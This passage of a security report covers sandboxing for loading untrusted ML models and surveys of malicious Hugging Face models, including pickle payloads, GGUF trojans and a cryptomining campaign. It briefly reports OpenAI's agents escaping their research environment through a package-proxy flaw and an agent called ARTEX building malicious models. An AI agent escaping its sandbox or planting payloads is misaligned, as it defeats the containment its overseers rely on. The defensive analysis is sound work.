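3. Inside the virtual machine, a script loads the model with `weights_only`. If that fails, the script uses ordinary pickle loading. It then writes the tensors to the output disk in safetensors format.
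4. The team shuts down the virtual machine and deletes everything except the output disk.
5. A small program outside checks the output and copies it if it passes.
6. The production server loads the safetensors file, using model code from a library the team already trusts.

If a payload runs in step 3, a reverse shell can't connect and a credential stealer finds no credentials. A payload that becomes root controls only a machine that the team is about to delete. To do more damage, the payload would have to exploit the hypervisor or the program that reads its output.

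Step 5 has to treat the output disk as hostile because a payload could have written anything to it. The checking program should read the disk as a plain sequence of bytes and not open it as a normal disk, because the host's code for reading disks can have flaws too. The program then compares the header with the model's known design and rejects the file if any tensor has an unexpected name or the wrong size. For example, a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes.

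The configuration and chat template are copied from the original repository only if someone has reviewed them, because unreviewed copies would bring back some of the risks that the conversion removed.

The process adds fairly little overhead. At 500 MB per second, copying the model in or out takes 28 seconds. The virtual machine needs more than 14 GB of memory, but only for a few minutes. The team should create a new virtual machine for each model. Otherwise a payload from one model could alter the next, or copy a private model into an output file that the team later shares.

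A backdoor in the weights survives the conversion, and a payload could add one before the script saves them. Adding it then gives the attacker little extra power, because whoever made the file could have changed the weights in advance. If the original developer has published trustworthy weights, the team should compare them with the converted file rather than the pickle.

### Four kinds of harm against each layer

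The table assumes that each layer works as designed and that the administrator has added no other protection.

| Layer | Unauthorised network access | Exfiltration | Privilege escalation | Log tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `weights_only` or PickleBall | Prevented, since the payload can't run | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| safetensors | Prevented for the weights file only | Prevented for the weights file only | Prevented for the weights file only | Prevented for the weights file only |
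| Operating-system limits | Stopped if the rules forbid connections | Stopped if the rules forbid connections | Harder, but the kernel is exposed | Limited to files the loader may write |
| Container | Usually possible | Possible for anything inside | Harder, but the kernel is exposed | Logs inside at risk, host's logs protected |
| gVisor | Usually possible | Possible for anything inside | Much harder, except through GPU drivers | Logs inside at risk, host's logs protected |
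| Virtual machine | Possible if it has a network connection | Possible for anything inside | Possible inside, very hard beyond it | Logs inside at risk, host's logs protected |
| Separate machine without credentials | Possible unless a firewall prevents it | Little of value to take | Possible, but gains only that machine | All local logs at risk, copies elsewhere protected |

The outer layers protect well against privilege escalation but don't by themselves stop a payload from using the network. A virtual machine with an open internet connection and a cloud key protects the host well, but it doesn't keep an attacker out of the cloud account. The virtual machine in the conversion example avoids this problem because it has neither a connection nor a key.

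None of the layers stops a hostile model from giving harmful answers, because the model's output has to leave the sandbox for the model to be useful.

### When the sandbox contains something valuable

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face tested two sandboxes, and each had a weakness that stronger isolation would not have fixed.

According to Elastic, the intruder's first success was reading credentials that were already available to a Hugging Face dataset worker. Running the worker in a virtual machine would not have prevented this if the same credentials were inside it. Administrators should therefore check what a sandbox contains before paying for stronger isolation.

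OpenAI's agents escaped from their research environment through a flaw in the proxy that fetched software packages for them. Any service that a sandbox can contact is part of its boundary, so it must be secured as carefully as the hypervisor. It is safer to copy the necessary packages into the sandbox beforehand and not connect it to a package service at all. This may be impractical for an agent that works for days and needs packages nobody predicted. In that case, the next best choice is a separate package service that no trusted system uses.

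### Do safe formats make sandboxes unnecessary?

Some people argue that if everyone used safetensors, there would be no reason to isolate the programs that load models. This is a serious argument. According to Kellas and colleagues, almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, and that kind of payload can't run from a safetensors file. The format also protects users who know nothing about security, whereas a sandbox has to be set up correctly to work.

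But the weights are only one part of a model repository. The flaw in the transformers library that Hugging Face fixed in March 2026 began with a value in the configuration, which a repository needs whatever format its weights are in. Cherny found that NeMo, NVIDIA's software for building language models, had `trust_remote_code=True` hardcoded in several of its import functions. Importing a model with those functions also ran any Python files that came with it, regardless of the weights' format.

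One view is that loaders will always have flaws, so every untrusted model should run in a sandbox. Google's security team came close to this view when it told Digregorio and colleagues that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". PyTorch's security policy recommends both a sandbox and a safer format for untrusted models.

The evidence for this view comes mostly from loaders that do complicated work. Keras and Skops rebuild whole models from a description, and `weights_only` has to interpret pickle instructions. Digregorio and colleagues themselves argue that a more expressive format gives an attacker more to work with. By the same reasoning, a program that only reads numbers should have far fewer flaws, so the failures in Keras are a poor reason to treat a safetensors file like a pickle.

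How much isolation makes sense depends on what the team is loading. For safetensors weights with a reviewed configuration and code from a well-maintained library, a container with few privileges and no unnecessary credentials is a reasonable choice. A pickle file that `weights_only` rejects, or a model that needs its own Python code, should go in a virtual machine with no secrets and no network connection.

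Isolation is useful even with a good loader, because people are slow to install fixes. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of Keras 3.9.0, which contained important security fixes, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most of the newer releases. On a machine with an outdated loader, the sandbox may be the only protection against a flaw that the loader's developers have already fixed.

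## How much harm has been recorded

How much isolation is worth paying for depends partly on how often models are hostile and what they have cost their victims. Published figures for Hugging Face range from five malicious models to 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues", largely because they count different things. People often confuse five counts:

- Flagged files, in which a scanner found something it treats as risky.
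- Confirmed malicious files, which an analyst has examined and judged hostile.
- Downloads, which include automated systems, repeat visits and any traffic the attacker generates to look popular.
- Affected machines, on which the payload actually ran.
- Victims with a known loss of money, data or computing time.

Some large totals don't belong under any of these headings. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised fake game cheats. One installer contained a program that steals information, but people could fall victim without loading a model.

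### Scanner warnings

*4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, reports 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, found by scanning 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by 1 April 2025. The company's scanner flags any code execution as unsafe, regardless of its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That rule is sensible for deciding what to load, but it makes the total useless as a count of attacks. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless cited the total in May when arguing that the problem "has scaled".

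JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, analysed all the models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" after scanning their pickle files. It concluded in 2025 that more than 96% were false alarms. About 28,000 more models, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, had the milder label "suspicious".

### Surveys of malicious models

In 2024 JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary of that research, adds that about 20% of them opened a reverse shell and 95% were PyTorch models. JFrog had removed false alarms from the count, but it also said that most "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers and bounty hunters. It's unclear how many of the 100 were theirs.

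In the other early survey, *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues ran a scanner called MalHug for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from pickle files, Keras models and the scripts that load datasets, then traces data through that code to check, for example, whether the contents of a private file reach a function that sends them over the network. It found 91 malicious models, and 9 malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. The researchers rated GGUF as secure and did not target it.

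A later survey, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, examined the chat templates of about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 templates to inspect, and none was malicious. Hodgkinson called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited". The survey downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file to save time, so it would have missed a program at the end, where the Mir2k trojan was.

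*Canary*, an undated audit, reports 24 malicious templates. It counts any template that secretly changes a model's answers, including by suppressing content, so most of the 24 may not have endangered the computer running the model.

| Survey | Models searched | Found malicious | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes*, 2024 | 705,000, mainly for hostile pickle and Keras files | 91 | 129 |
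| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | About 156,000 GGUF | 0 | 0 |
| *Canary*, undated | 185,000 GGUF | 24 | 130 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 | 22 |

The surveys looked for different attacks, so the last column doesn't show a trend. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) gives a newer total of 495 malicious models with live payloads, but not the number of models JFrog searched.

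### The Malspark scan of 26 November 2026

Düzgün carried out the largest of these searches as part of a project called Malspark. The search covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and looked for hostile chat templates and data after the last tensor of a GGUF file. According to ThreatRoundup, it scanned 572,184 templates without running them. Faisal gives the size of the GGUF repositories as 2.56 petabytes.

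The scan found five malicious repositories, two from Mir2k and three from timdedid. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads in total, 1,488 of them for one Mir2k model. The three timdedid repositories contained the same model.

The rate depends on the choice of denominator:

- 5 ÷ 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million repositories.
- 5 ÷ 226,310 is about 22 per million GGUF repositories, or one in 45,000.

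The second rate is more useful to someone choosing a GGUF model, since most of the other repositories could not have contained this kind of trojan. An even narrower group may be relevant, because all five repositories advertised models with their safeguards removed, according to KIberblick. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models had tags of that kind in July. Five in 6,500 is one in 1,300, though this is only a rough figure because the tags and dates don't match exactly. Trying an uncensored model from a new account is still clearly riskier than downloading an official release.

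In the headline, Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many machines the two accounts infected. The total also excludes 173 downloads of the copy on Ollama.

The scan could not find several kinds of attack:

- Payloads in pickle files or in a model's own Python code. The second group is large: Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, studied about 45,000 repositories with custom loading code on five hubs.
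- Backdoors in the weights, and configurations that exploit a flaw in the loader.
- Malicious datasets, private repositories and models on other hubs.
- Models that Hugging Face had already removed. These include the fake models built by the ARTEX agent, which ThreatRoundup reports the company disabled on 24 November, two days before the scan.

Five is therefore the minimum for two methods of attack on one day.

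### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

A campaign that autumn used one of the methods Düzgün's scan did not cover. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises Pluto Security's report on it for the Russian trade press. From September 2026, seven Hugging Face accounts published 31 malicious repositories that posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker targeted servers that had graphics processors and ran models with the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

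The attack needed only a user who had switched on `trust_remote_code`, and it exploited no software flaw. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, and a later one included a script for escaping from a container to the host.

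Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's scanners did not detect the threat.

The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for a single model. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, and warns against counting each download as an infected server. If each of the 28,412 downloads had led to ten days of mining on one graphics processor, $5,000 would work out to less than two cents per processor per day. That is very little for such hardware, so most downloads probably did not lead to a lasting infection. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps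 because an administrator intervened.

This is the best evidence so far that a malicious model made money for its author. The victims' losses are harder to estimate because they include electricity and lost processor time. Any credentials that the reverse shells exposed could be worth far more than $5,000.

Four campaigns from 2026 illustrate how far apart the five counts can be:

| Campaign | Flagged by the hub's scanners | Confirmed malicious repositories | Downloads | Machines known to have run the payload, outside tests | Known loss |
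|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | No | 1 | 108 | None | None |
| Qwen2 miners, September–October | No | 31 | Over 32,000 | 9 | Computing time that earned about $5,000 |
| Mir2k and "timdedid", November | No | 5 | 2,428 | None | None |
| ARTEX agent, November | Not the second model | 2 | Not reported | 1, the attacker's own | The attacker's own credentials |

Download counts are the least reliable of these figures. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers that number "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

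### Packages reach far more machines

JFrog's 2026 report also lists 171,592 malicious packages on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages, or about 350 for every malicious model JFrog found. Three campaigns in which attackers hijacked existing packages led to more than two million downloads. In March, the two malicious releases of LiteLLM had about 49 times as many downloads in two and a half hours as Düzgün's five models had in total.

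Hijacked packages spread faster than malicious models because they already have users, and many of those users' build servers fetch the newest release automatically. A malicious model usually starts as a new repository that each user has to find and choose. The difference would shrink if an attacker took over the account that publishes a popular model, since programs that don't pin a revision would fetch the altered version.

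Companies also handle many more packages than models. JFrog stores 1.62 billion npm artifacts for its customers, compared with about 44,000 from Hugging Face. But traffic in the Hugging Face artifacts grew about 13-fold in a year, so the gap in exposure may narrow.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Many "malicious" models are demonstrations, which people who think the threat is exaggerated can cite in support. Protect AI's bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws in model files, received more than 200 reports in about six months. Researchers often upload a working example to prove that a flaw is real. One Hugging Face account, ScrynStore, lists 51 models, and the most recent are labelled as proofs of concept. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte file that demonstrated a bug, then apologised after the uploader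 explained its purpose.

Security companies themselves can blur the distinction between demonstrations and real attacks. In its 2025 post, JFrog described a model that opens the Windows calculator as having "clear malicious intent". The model came from an account called MustEr, which JFrog's own researchers had used for a demonstration a year earlier.

The known losses are also small. In three years of reports about malicious models on Hugging Face, only one campaign has a measured income, about $5,000, and no named company is reported to have lost data because it loaded one of these models. Many attacks also work only if the user switches off a protection or pastes a command.

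This was a fair description of the evidence up to 2025. Even then, CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports that a ReversingLabs researcher thought two malicious models looked like tests but still called the method a "legitimate" threat. The 2026 campaigns are harder to dismiss as tests because they involved deleting rival miners and stealing browser passwords, which demonstrating a bug doesn't require. Rapid7 also attributes the remote-access trojans it found in model files to malicious actors.

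### The case that the harm is undercounted

People who take the threat more seriously argue that researchers mostly find attackers who make mistakes, so surveys may miss more careful ones. Pluto Security's first discovery depended on forgotten backup files, and JFrog learned who had built the ARTEX models because the agent infected itself.

The type of harm also affects what outsiders can see. Cryptocurrency mining slows the victim's machine and produces income that researchers can estimate from a wallet. A stolen cloud key causes no visible loss until somebody uses it, perhaps months later. That use looks like an ordinary login, so the victim may never connect it with the model. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread mining, but weak evidence against credential theft.

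A rare attack can be expensive if it reaches a machine with broad rights, as the hostile datasets did at Hugging Face in July. Suppose one model in 100,000 is hostile and a breach of a privileged server costs $10 million. The expected loss is then $100 for each model loaded there, far more than it costs to convert the file in an isolated virtual machine. The same odds hardly matter on a machine with nothing worth stealing, so an organisation can choose precautions for each machine without settling the wider dispute.

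Undercounting does not justify any particular larger number, though. The 352,000 warnings that some people cite as evidence of widespread undetected harm are for files that scanners flagged, most of which are probably harmless.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Two independent scans of the same repositories would give an estimate of how many malicious models both had missed. If the first finds *a* models, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both lists, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. For example, if the scans find 60 and 50 models with 30 in common, the estimate is 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. The method assumes that the second scan is no more likely to find a model the first found than one it missed. Scanners tend to miss the same models, so the true number would probably be higher. The researchers would also have to publish their definition of "malicious"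 and list demonstrations separately.

Hugging Face could help by publishing how many separate organisations downloaded each model it removes, excluding automated traffic. If the 28,412 downloads came from a few dozen build systems, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Makers of security software could also report how often a program started a shell or contacted an unfamiliar address while loading a model.

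The most useful data would come from investigations of stolen credentials. If investigators examined 500 randomly chosen thefts and traced none to a model, the true share would very likely be below 0.6%, and the sceptics would be largely right. If they traced 20 to models, the share would be about 4%, which would be a serious problem given how few companies now check for it. In either case, investigators would need to know which models each machine had loaded, and many organisations keep no record of that.
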